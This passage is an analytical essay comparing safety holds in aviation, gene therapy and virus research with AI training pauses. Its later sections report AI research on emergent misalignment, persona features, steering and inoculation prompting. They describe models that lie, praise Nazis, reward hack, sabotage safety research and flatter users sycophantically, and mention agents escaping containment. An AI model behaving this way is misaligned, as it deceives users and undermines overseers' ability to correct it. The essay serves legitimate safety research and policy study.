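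The revised MCAS compares the readings of the two sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high. It can move the stabiliser only a limited distance, so that pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. Two days before it grounded the aircraft, the FAA expected to require changes of this kind by April 2019. The grounding lasted until November 2020.

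Further discoveries added to the delay. In June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator found that a fault in a flight computer's microprocessor could also drive the stabiliser the wrong way, and that a crew might not recover in time. The MAX had two flight control computers but relied on one at a time, so Boeing rewrote the software to make them check each other. Engineers then found that some of the stabiliser's control wires ran too close together, and a short circuit might move the stabiliser without any command. Boeing had sold the MAX partly on the promise that pilots of older 737s would need no simulator training, but in January 2020 it recommended such training for every MAX pilot.

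Regulators also became less willing to take Boeing's word. The company had made MCAS much more powerful late in development, and an international review found that FAA staff had not fully understood the system when they certified the aircraft. MCAS met most of the criteria for a local defect, but it had got through a process that was supposed to catch such faults, so regulators had reason to doubt other work that had gone through the same process. Canadian and European authorities did their own reviews, and Europe did not clear the aircraft until January 2021.

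Like the 787, the MAX could be repaired without agreement on why a part had failed. Ethiopian investigators attributed the sensor's failure on Flight 302 to an electrical fault, while American investigators thought a bird had probably hit it. The new software tolerates a bad reading from one sensor whatever the cause.

In the years after the MAX returned, investigators did not trace another crash to MCAS. In January 2024, however, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft for about three weeks while airlines inspected the panels. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had refitted the panel without the four bolts that should have held it. This hold was much more like the one over cracked bolts, because inspectors knew where to look and could see whether the bolts were there.

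### Gene therapy for X-linked SCID

Boys with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency, or X-SCID, are born with almost no working immune cells because of a fault in one gene, and most die in infancy without treatment. A bone marrow transplant from a matched sibling usually works well, but many have no such donor. In 1999, doctors in Paris began removing blood stem cells from these boys, inserting a working copy of the gene with a modified mouse retrovirus, and returning the cells. Most of the boys developed functioning immune systems, which was one of the first clear successes of gene therapy.

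A retrovirus inserts its genetic material into the chromosomes of the cell it enters, at a place nobody can choose in advance. In 2002, nearly three years after treatment, one of the boys developed leukaemia, and a second did so a few months later. The French team found that in both boys the virus had inserted itself near a gene called *LMO2*. Immature blood cells use this gene, and T cells normally switch it off as they develop. The ends of the virus contained enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of nearby genes, and these had switched *LMO2* back on, and the cells multiplied.

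The Paris team stopped treating patients in 2002, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halted similar American trials. After the second case, in January 2003, the FDA widened the hold to 27 more trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells, including trials for other diseases. An advisory committee met at the end of February and advised limiting the X-SCID treatment to children for whom a transplant had failed or was not an option. That spring the FDA began letting trials resume one at a time, with closer monitoring and stronger warnings for families.

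Scientists had identified a convincing cause within months, far sooner than for the 787, but nobody had fixed the problem when the holds began to lift. The vector, a virus that carries a gene, was the same as before, but the judgement about who should receive it had changed. For a baby with no suitable donor, treatment could still be better than the alternative, despite a real risk of leukaemia. Across the Paris trial and a similar trial in London, five of the 20 boys developed leukaemia between two and nearly six years after treatment, and one of them died.

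Researchers later repaired the vector by deleting the enhancers from the ends of the virus and putting a weaker switch inside it to run the therapeutic gene. A trial of this "self-inactivating" vector opened in 2010, about eight years after the first leukaemia. In 2014, doctors reported that eight of nine boys were alive and none had leukaemia. The ninth had died of an infection he already had when he was treated. The new vector had also inserted itself near known cancer genes less often than the old one did. In 2019, doctors in the United States reported good early results in eight infants treated with a vector based on lentiviruses, a different group of retroviruses that tend to insert themselves in less dangerous places.

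These results are encouraging, but the first could not have come in time to end a short hold. The original leukaemias took years to appear, so doctors had to follow the boys for years before the absence of leukaemia meant much. Counting insertion sites gave earlier but indirect evidence, since most insertions near a cancer gene never lead to cancer.

### Skysona

Skysona shows how far the repair could be trusted in other treatments. The American company bluebird bio developed it for cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the insulation around nerves in the brains of young boys. It uses a self-inactivating lentiviral vector, with the enhancers removed from its ends. However, to make enough of the missing protein, the developers put a strong switch from a mouse retrovirus inside the vector.

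In August 2021, the FDA put the trials on hold after a patient developed myelodysplastic syndrome, a blood cancer that can turn into leukaemia. In September 2022, it lifted the hold and approved the treatment with a prominent warning, although three patients were known to have blood cancer by then. The disease being treated is usually fatal, and many boys with it have no matched donor. By 2024, doctors had reported seven cases of blood cancer among the 67 boys in the trials. In most of these cases, the vector had inserted itself near the gene *MECOM*, which can drive blood cancers when switched on. Six of the seven cases were in one of the two trials, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

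The count had reached ten of 67, or about 15%, by the summer of 2025. That August, the FDA restricted Skysona to boys without a suitable matched donor but did not withdraw it.

Doctors could describe the fault in the first X-SCID vector precisely, as an enhancer in the wrong place. Removing it helped, but another part of a vector could cause the same kind of fault. As with X-SCID, the FDA ended the hold on Skysona by deciding that some patients were better off taking the risk, while cancers were still occurring.

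### The Airbus A320

The recall of the Airbus A320 family in November 2025 was much quicker. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots. The crew diverted to Tampa, and at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus traced the event to a computer that turns the pilots' commands into movements of the control surfaces on the wings and tail. It concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in computers of this type running a recent version of the software.

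On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to fix affected aircraft before their next flight, and the European regulator made this compulsory. The order covered about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service. For most of them, airlines reloaded the previous version of the software, which took a few hours. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting to be fixed.

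Some space weather specialists disputed even this explanation, saying that solar radiation had been unremarkable on the day of the flight and that they suspected a cosmic ray from outside the solar system. Airlines did not need to know which it was. The older software had been in service for years, so going back to it required much less new evidence than Boeing's redesigned battery had. AI developers can sometimes likewise return to an earlier model, though they lose whatever the newer one did better.

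### How the cases compare with the premises

| Hold | Length | Was the fault local? | Did anyone find the root cause? | What ended the hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787, 2013 | About three months | Yes, in the battery system | No, not inside the cells | Many small improvements and a containment system |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–20 | 20 months | At first; the review then found other faults | Yes, for MCAS | New software, wiring changes and pilot training |
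| US retroviral trials, 2003 | A few months for the first to resume | Yes, in the vector | Yes | Narrower use and closer monitoring |
| Skysona trials, 2021–22 | About 13 months | Partly | Largely | A judgement that benefits outweighed the risk |
| Airbus A320, 2025 | Hours or days for most aircraft | Yes, in one computer | Mostly; the source of the radiation is disputed | A return to the previous software |

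Premise 1, that the short holds which worked mostly removed a discrete fault, fits the aircraft reasonably well but not the gene therapy trials of 2003, which resumed with the fault still in the vector. Premise 2 requires people to find the fault, repair it and check the repair during the hold, and only the A320 comes close to meeting it in full.

How long these holds lasted depended little on whether people knew the cause and more on how quickly they could test a proposed fix. Boeing could set a battery on fire in a laboratory and get a result the same day, while the doctors who redesigned the X-SCID vector had to wait years to see how the treated children fared.

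## Holds begun before any fault was known

If Premise 4 is right that a hold helps only by repair, a hold that begins before anyone can name a fault is useful only if someone later finds one and fixes it. In 1954, for example, an airline grounded its Comet jets after a crash that nobody could explain. In 1974, biologists put off experiments with a new technique that had not yet harmed anyone, and in 2014 the US government stopped paying for some research on dangerous viruses.

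### The de Havilland Comet

In May 1952, the Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, and the difference in pressure between its cabin and the air outside was about 50% greater than usual. On 10 January 1954, a Comet belonging to the British airline BOAC broke up near the island of Elba as it climbed through about 27,000 feet, killing all 35 people on board.

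BOAC stopped its Comet services at once, although the government had left the aircraft's certificate in force. A committee under Charles Abell, a senior BOAC engineer, then listed everything that might have gone wrong. Lord Cohen, who later led the public inquiry, went through the list in the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955). It included vibrating control surfaces, severe gusts, faulty controls, a burst cabin, an engine fire and metal fatigue, in which repeated loading breaks metal that could bear a much larger steady load. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause. Engineers made many modifications, and even fitted steel plate around the engines in case a turbine blade broke off, which had never happened with that engine.

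Lord Brabazon, who chaired the board that advised on airworthiness, told the minister that nobody had found a definite cause. But he believed the modifications would "cover every possibility that imagination has suggested as a likely cause", and a separate safety board also recommended resuming normal flights. Comets resumed passenger flights on 23 March. On 8 April, a modified Comet broke up near Naples at a similar point in its climb from Rome, killing 21 people.

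BOAC stopped flying the Comet again, and this time the government withdrew the certificate. Arnold Hall, who directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, decided to test a complete cabin. His engineers took a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights and built a tank around its fuselage. They filled the cabin and the tank with water, then pumped more water into the cabin until the pressure difference matched that of a flight. The water outside supported the weight of the water inside, so the cabin carried no load that it wouldn't carry in flight. Water barely compresses, so a cabin that burst would stay largely intact for engineers to examine, whereas one pressurised with air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb. The engineers could put the aircraft through years of flying within weeks by repeatedly raising and lowering the pressure and bending the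 wings to imitate gusts.

After the equivalent of 1,830 more flights, the cabin split open from the corner of a window. Algae in the water had discoloured part of the crack, which showed that the crack had been there for several cycles before it spread. Engineers then measured the strain near other windows and estimated that the stress at the corner exceeded 40,000 pounds per square inch in normal flight. The metal broke at about 65,000. De Havilland, the manufacturer, had calculated 28,000, but that figure was an average over two or three inches of skin, so it missed the peak at the edge.

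De Havilland had also done a fatigue test in 1953, in which a section of cabin withstood 18,000 pressurisations. This was far more than the 10,000 flights the company expected of a Comet, and it was the main reason its designers did not suspect the cabin after Elba. But engineers had already strength-tested the same section at up to twice the working pressure. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the overload had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in any Comet in service. British rules later required manufacturers to do fatigue tests on a cabin not already used for strength tests.

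The tank test showed that fatigue could destroy a Comet's cabin, but not that it had destroyed the one at Elba. Hall's team dropped wooden models from a balloon to see how the pieces would have fallen, and widened the search of the seabed. An Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with signs of fatigue beside a window. Walter Tye, the airworthiness board's chief technical officer, still thought it improbable that two cabins would fail at around 1,000 flights if a typical one lasted about 3,000, as the one in the tank had. Percy Walker, who ran the laboratory's structures department, replied that the lives of supposedly identical structures can vary by at least nine to one under such high stress, and that these three varied by little more than three to one. Cohen accepted fatigue as the cause at Elba. The Naples wreckage lay too deep to recover, so for that crash Cohen could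 say only that the same cause was possible.

The January hold therefore ended with many repairs, none of which dealt with the fault. The committee had considered both fatigue and a burst cabin, but it had looked for fatigue mainly in the wings and for weakness mainly in the window panels. Boeing also lacked a diagnosis for the 787, but its battery enclosure would contain a fire whatever the cause. Nobody could have built anything similar around a passenger cabin, so the Comet's engineers needed the right diagnosis.

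Cohen did not blame anyone for letting the flights resume. Airlines did not normally ground a whole aircraft type over one unexplained accident, and in March investigators had little wreckage and did not expect to find much more. By the end of August they had recovered about 70% of the Elba aircraft, so a longer hold would have given the people deciding when to resume flights evidence they had not expected.

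The April hold is the best evidence in the record against premise 4. It began before anyone knew the cause of the crashes, and the grounded Comets included at least one that had already made more flights than the aircraft lost at Naples. Grounding them very probably saved lives before the tank test revealed anything, and airlines never got those aircraft back repaired. According to the newspaper report *"Slight" Changes Needed*, Hall had told the inquiry that the Comet needed only a thicker skin and some strengthening. But in February 1955 a minister told the House of Commons that the Comet I would need "extensive and costly modifications" (Hansard, 1955). Passengers did not fly on a Comet again until 1958, when airlines introduced the redesigned Comet 4.

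The January hold also kept people out of danger while it lasted, but fatigue depends on the number of flights rather than on the date. An aircraft grounded for ten weeks had as many flights left before it failed as it had when the hold began. Waiting without a diagnosis therefore only delays an accident from a hazard like this.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the result into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. They usually used *E. coli*, which commonly lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with other species, including some that cause disease. Some biologists worried that bacteria carrying a gene from a cancer virus, for example, might escape from a laboratory and spread.

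In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten others published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers around the world to hold off. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, named two types of experiment:

- making new plasmids (small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on) that might give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have;
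- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself.

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" asked researchers to think carefully before joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but not to stop. The letter acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since few researchers had done experiments on the hazards. Its hold on other experiments was to last until researchers had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The hold could therefore end before anyone knew how dangerous the experiments were.

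This was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and researchers universally observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975, and lawyers and journalists also attended. They adopted two principles, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*: researchers should treat containment as an essential part of experimental design, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Most of the work could resume on this basis, about seven months after the letter, but participants advised against a few of the most dangerous experiments.

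The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned the principles into detailed guidelines and released them on 23 June 1976 (NIH, 1976). According to the abstract of *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, they were stricter than the scientists at Asilomar had recommended. The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier.

The physical barriers had four levels, from P1, which meant ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which meant a sealed facility with airlocks and closed cabinets, like those used for the deadliest viruses. The biological barriers had three levels for work with *E. coli*. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain that survived poorly in the gut. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacteria until no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 strain whose weakness researchers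 had also confirmed in tests on animals or people.

The weakened bacteria were not enough by themselves, because a millilitre of dense culture can contain a billion cells, and even an EK2 strain might leave about ten survivors after a small spill. Riskier experiments therefore needed stricter laboratory containment as well as weaker bacteria. Cloning random pieces of primate DNA required either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria, because scientists thought primate DNA was the most likely to carry viruses that could infect people.

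At first the guidelines applied only to research that NIH funded. Other federal agencies later agreed to impose them on the researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but private companies could still choose whether to follow them.

Evidence about the hazard came mostly after the hold had ended. In 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to make the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* cause epidemics. NIH scientists then tested one of the original fears by putting DNA from a mouse cancer virus into *E. coli*, under the strictest containment, and exposing mice to the bacteria. They found the viral DNA much less infectious in this form than as an ordinary virus. NIH began relaxing its guidelines around the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little more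 than ordinary precautions. NIH is still revising the guidelines, and a draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend them to all biohazards while reducing the requirements for low-risk work.

Critics concluded that scientists had frightened themselves and the public over nothing, and that the guidelines had delayed useful research and encouraged politicians to regulate biology. James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon decided it was a mistake. Defenders reply that nobody knew in 1974 that the hazard was small, and that researchers learned this partly from experiments done under containment. Berg also thought the scientists' openness had earned them the public's trust.

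The defenders are right that the decision should be judged on what people knew at the time. The lack of accidents in the late 1970s is weak evidence for either side, because the experiments may have been harmless or the containment may have worked. The record since NIH relaxed the rules is better evidence that the common experiments were fairly safe all along.

If they were, the hold probably prevented little harm. But it gave scientists time to agree on containment, which would have mattered a great deal if the hazard had been real, so a supporter of premise 4 would be wrong to conclude that it did not help at all. Still, the case is stronger evidence that a hold can end without a repair than that it can prevent a disaster without one.

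### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus or other microbe a new ability, such as spreading more easily. In 2011, two teams reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days while people debated it, but the pause lasted about a year.

In October 2014, after several laboratory mistakes that year, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus. These were local failures that better procedures could have prevented, but they made people ask what would happen if the same kind of mistake involved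 a virus that scientists had made more dangerous. The government initially stopped 21 projects and later exempted ten of them.

The government then commissioned a risk and benefit assessment from a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, which produced more than 1,000 pages. Gryphon mostly compared the danger of working with an altered virus to that of a natural one. It said much less about how often a virus would escape, because nobody had good data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes.

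Scientists disagreed about that number. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and a colleague estimated that each year of work on such a flu virus in one laboratory carried between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, put the risk millions of times lower. The three-year funding pause could not settle the disagreement because it produced no data on these rare accidents.

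In December 2017, the government lifted the pause and introduced a review framework. A health department committee would examine proposals likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen. Its members would ask whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. The committee reviewed only a handful of projects in the following years. Some critics thought too much research went unreviewed, especially after the Covid-19 pandemic led to a bitter argument about whether the virus had come from a laboratory.

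The pause settled who would review the research and what they would ask, but not how dangerous the research was. Even the agreement on procedure did not last. The government published a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House ordered officials by executive order to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research". Officials missed the September deadline, as Reason (2025) reported, and did not release a replacement until July 2026.

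The United States Government's (2026) new policy bars federal agencies from funding research that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven outcomes, which include making a microbe spread more easily, making it resistant to treatment and bringing back an extinct one. An independent body must first review any project that might produce such an outcome to make sure that the ban does not cover it. Earlier rules centred on a limited list of pathogens, but Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, points out that this policy depends on the possible consequences of the research.

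The policy did not end the suspension. NIH told researchers on 28 July, in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that the projects it had flagged would remain paused until it issued its own requirements. The notice gives federal agencies 120 days to publish their guidance, although one passage of the policy allows 180. In *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported that 40 projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the policy might turn out too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

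Their complaints show how hard it is to decide what a hold over a general capability should cover. The definition of "dangerous" research has to be broad enough to stop risky work without also stopping studies that have little to do with pandemics.

### Whether AI developers can do small, contained experiments

The biologists who stopped in 1974 wanted to know whether their experiments were dangerous, but the obvious way to find out was to do them. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who attended Asilomar, asking how anyone could learn the truth "without taking a minimum of risk". Containment let researchers find out with less risk, by doing a small experiment in a sealed room with bacteria that would die outside it.

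This worked because researchers could weaken the bacteria without changing what they wanted to study. One EK2 strain needed nutrients that it would not find outside the laboratory, but it still copied the inserted DNA well. They could therefore learn what the DNA did while making an escape much less likely.

Such a separation may be harder with a general AI system. A small model is the natural equivalent of a weakened bacterium, but it may lack the abilities that cause concern. If it can't break out of a test environment, researchers can't learn much from it about whether a more capable model would try. This is close to Amodei's reason for thinking that a pause in 2023 would have taught people little. Researchers can learn more from a capable model, but it is harder to contain. Unlike bacteria, it may look for weaknesses in its containment, and the abilities researchers want to study may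 help it get out, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

AI researchers have some advantages over biologists. They can copy a model exactly, run the same test thousands of times, record everything the model does, and keep it on computers with no outside connection. This makes many useful experiments possible. Experiments are hardest to do on the most capable models, and on dispositions that appear only when a model has real access to people, money or other computers.

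Gain-of-function research is a closer parallel than recombinant DNA research. A scientist who wants to know whether a flu virus could become able to spread through the air may have to create one that does. If the experiment succeeds, the laboratory has a dangerous virus to contain, much as a developer who trains a model to find out what it can do ends up with a model that has those capabilities.

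### How these holds compare with the repaired artifacts

| Hold | Kind of worry | What people learned | What ended the hold | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787, 2013 | Burning batteries | How the damage spread, but not why the cells failed | A redesigned battery system with an enclosure | More cells failed, but the damage stayed contained |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–20 | Software that trusted one sensor | The cause, and several other faults | New software, wiring changes and pilot training | No further crash traced to that software |
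| US retroviral trials, 2003 | Leukaemia after gene therapy | How the virus had caused it | Narrower use and closer monitoring | Researchers later built a safer vector |
| Comet, January 1954 | One unexplained crash | Little | Repairs for guessed causes | Another crash 16 days later |
| Comet, April 1954 | Two unexplained crashes | Metal fatigue at the window corners | A redesigned aircraft, four years later | No similar break-ups of the new model |
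| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A general technique | Little at first; later, that most experiments were fairly safe | Graded containment | NIH relaxed the rules |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Research that makes viruses more dangerous | Some relative risks, but not how often accidents happen | Review of individual projects | New rules and another suspension |

Seven holds are too few to show what usually happens, especially since four of them concern aircraft. They therefore can't support premise 1, that the short holds which worked *mostly* removed a discrete fault. Premise 4 is easier to test because it says that repair is the *only* way a hold helps. One clear exception would refute it, and the April grounding of the Comet seems to be one.

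People also tend to choose examples of holds that ended in a repair. These are easy to remember as successes because there is a broken part, a new part and a date when flights resumed. A hold that prevented an accident by keeping people away from a danger leaves no such evidence, and some people will call it an overreaction, as critics did with the hold on recombinant DNA research.

This could distort the record a good deal. Suppose 20 holds had worked, ten through a repair and ten in some other way, and people remembered nine of the first group but only three of the second. Repairs would then account for nine of the 12 remembered successes, or 75%, when the true share was half. Premise 1 could therefore look well supported even if it were false.

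The Comet, recombinant DNA and gain-of-function cases have the opposite bias, because they were chosen as holds that began before anybody had found a fault. Adding them to the list does not reveal the true share either. To find it, somebody would have to collect every hold in a field over some period, including the forgotten ones, and record why each began before looking at how it turned out. In aviation, such a count might well support premise 1, since regulators usually ground aircraft over a particular part. It would be less informative about research on general techniques, where holds are rare.

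Even if the true share of repairs is lower than people remember, that is a weak argument for short pauses. The hold on recombinant DNA lasted about seven months and the hold on gain-of-function funding lasted just over three years, while the AI training pauses that companies announced in 2026 lasted weeks.

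## Whether a bad disposition can be found and removed from a trained model

The training pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, which might be long enough for developers to repair a fault if there were one. Premise 3 holds that a general system may contain no such fault. Since 2025, researchers have tested this fairly directly by deliberately giving models bad dispositions, then trying to find those dispositions or train them out. They have often succeeded when they knew what to look for. It has been harder to find a disposition that nobody had described, or to confirm that a repair had worked.

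### A narrow cause with broad effects

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

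According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when users had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The educational version is the more informative comparison because only the requests differed. The model seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant would slip flaws into a user's program, and to have applied it to other subjects.

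*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same result from training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested, among other things, robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also produced broad misalignment, which is a little surprising because a grader's score carries much less information than a written example.

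Wang and colleagues then mixed good and bad examples. Misalignment appeared once about 25% of the health advice, or about 75% of the code, was bad. The misalignment therefore had a discrete cause, and a developer who found the bad data could delete it, but this would help only with the next model because the existing one would already have learned from the data.

### Directions inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can add a chosen pattern to these numbers while the model runs, which pushes its output towards whatever the pattern represents. They call this steering. Wang and colleagues used it to look for the internal basis of emergent misalignment:

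1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler patterns called features, only a few of which are active at once. It produced 2.1 million features.
2. They put the same questions to GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and picked out 1,000 features whose activity had increased.
3. They steered the models with these features and kept the ten that had the strongest effect on misalignment.
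4. They looked at which texts made each of the ten most active.

The most powerful feature was active mainly on speech by morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o towards it caused misalignment, and steering a misaligned model away from it suppressed the bad behaviour. Several of the other features related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues think that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including nasty ones. In their view, fine-tuning on bad answers makes a nasty character more active, because such a character would be likely to give those answers, and the model takes on the rest of that character's personality too.

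The toxic persona feature also gave early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the model had misbehaved on any of the test questions.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature could make an aligned model misbehave up to 62% of the time, or bring a misaligned one almost back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

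Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, are a simpler way to monitor and adjust a trait. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a plain-language description of the trait and produces two groups of responses, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't. The persona vector *v* is the average activation in the first group minus the average in the second. Adding *αv* to the model's activations strengthens the trait when *α* is positive and suppresses it when *α* is negative. Developers can also monitor the trait by measuring how far the activations point along *v*.

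These results are evidence that researchers can find a bad disposition even in a general system. A broad disposition can have a fairly compact basis, and researchers can recognise it in models they didn't train. But steering is closer to containment than to repair. It masks the disposition but leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without steering gets the old behaviour back.

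### Training the disposition out

Further training does change the weights. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that had learned from insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour remained slightly above normal levels even after several times as much training. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so it had lost more of the broad misbehaviour than of the insecure coding that led to it.

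Some evidence suggests that good dispositions spread in a similar way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning to encourage beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The model's behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in subjects outside its training, and the gains held up when testers tried to undermine them.

A repair that takes 120 examples would fit easily into a two-week pause, but two studies from 2026 give reasons to be careful about it.

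Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternately trained a Qwen model on risky and safe financial advice. At first, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Training on 40 safe examples was enough to produce a large drop in misaligned answers, and the model then stayed aligned even when the researchers trained it on risky advice again. Once they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model a second time. This shows that something as superficial as the length of an answer can make a repair look better than it is. It doesn't show that OpenAI's repair was an illusion, because the researchers mainly used one model and one subject.

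The other study, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), found that a repaired model may still misbehave in particular circumstances. The researchers tried several remedies for emergent misalignment, then changed the test questions to resemble the harmful training data. In one experiment, they diluted insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o trained on a mixture containing 20% insecure code answered the usual questions almost perfectly, but 22% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers told it to format them as Python text.

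In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, most of which were normal, but every fish dish contained poison. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but almost 9% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues also trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation. This almost eliminated misaligned answers on the standard test. The rate with the Python format was only about 0.4%, although that was ten times the standard rate. The experiments were small and artificial, and all the remedies did some good, but a developer who ran only the standard tests would have thought each of these models was fixed. The researchers had to know what the bad training data looked like to find the remaining fault, and a developer dealing with an accidental flaw might not know that.

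### Misalignment that starts with reward hacking

Reward hacking happens by accident in ordinary training, so its side effects matter more than those of training on poisoned recipes, which nobody is likely to do with a commercial model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety research.

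Anthropic tried several remedies, and inoculation prompting was the most reliable. During training, the developer adds an instruction telling the model that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating no longer implies that it is an assistant that defies its developers, so the broader misbehaviour mostly fails to develop. The educational version of the insecure code probably did no harm for the same reason.

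In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the problem and the remedy in an open-weight Llama model. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so cheating was usually the only way to pass. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but those trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never cheated.

The two researchers then tried to inoculate the model before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 made-up articles and other documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. This appeared to work, since the model described reward hacking favourably, kept that view when someone argued against it, and approved of its own cheating. Yet after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model with no inoculation. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37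 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had made no difference, the four runs with them would have had the four highest scores only one time in 126.

Jose and Stastny think such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, in this case the association between cheating and being bad. The result is worrying for a developer deciding whether to end a pause, because the model passed every check of whether it had learned the lesson and the failure appeared only after more training.

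Inoculation prompting has weaknesses too. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit on the models it covered. Dubiński and colleagues found that an inoculation prompt can become a trigger for misaligned behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well when they removed the instruction but gave misaligned answers when they told it to be "maximally truth-seeking", which had no such effect on the original model. The problem was smaller when models learned from their own answers, as they do in reinforcement learning, so Anthropic's use of the method may be safer than this experiment suggests.

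### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a widely used model. The new version turned out to have a bad disposition: it was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

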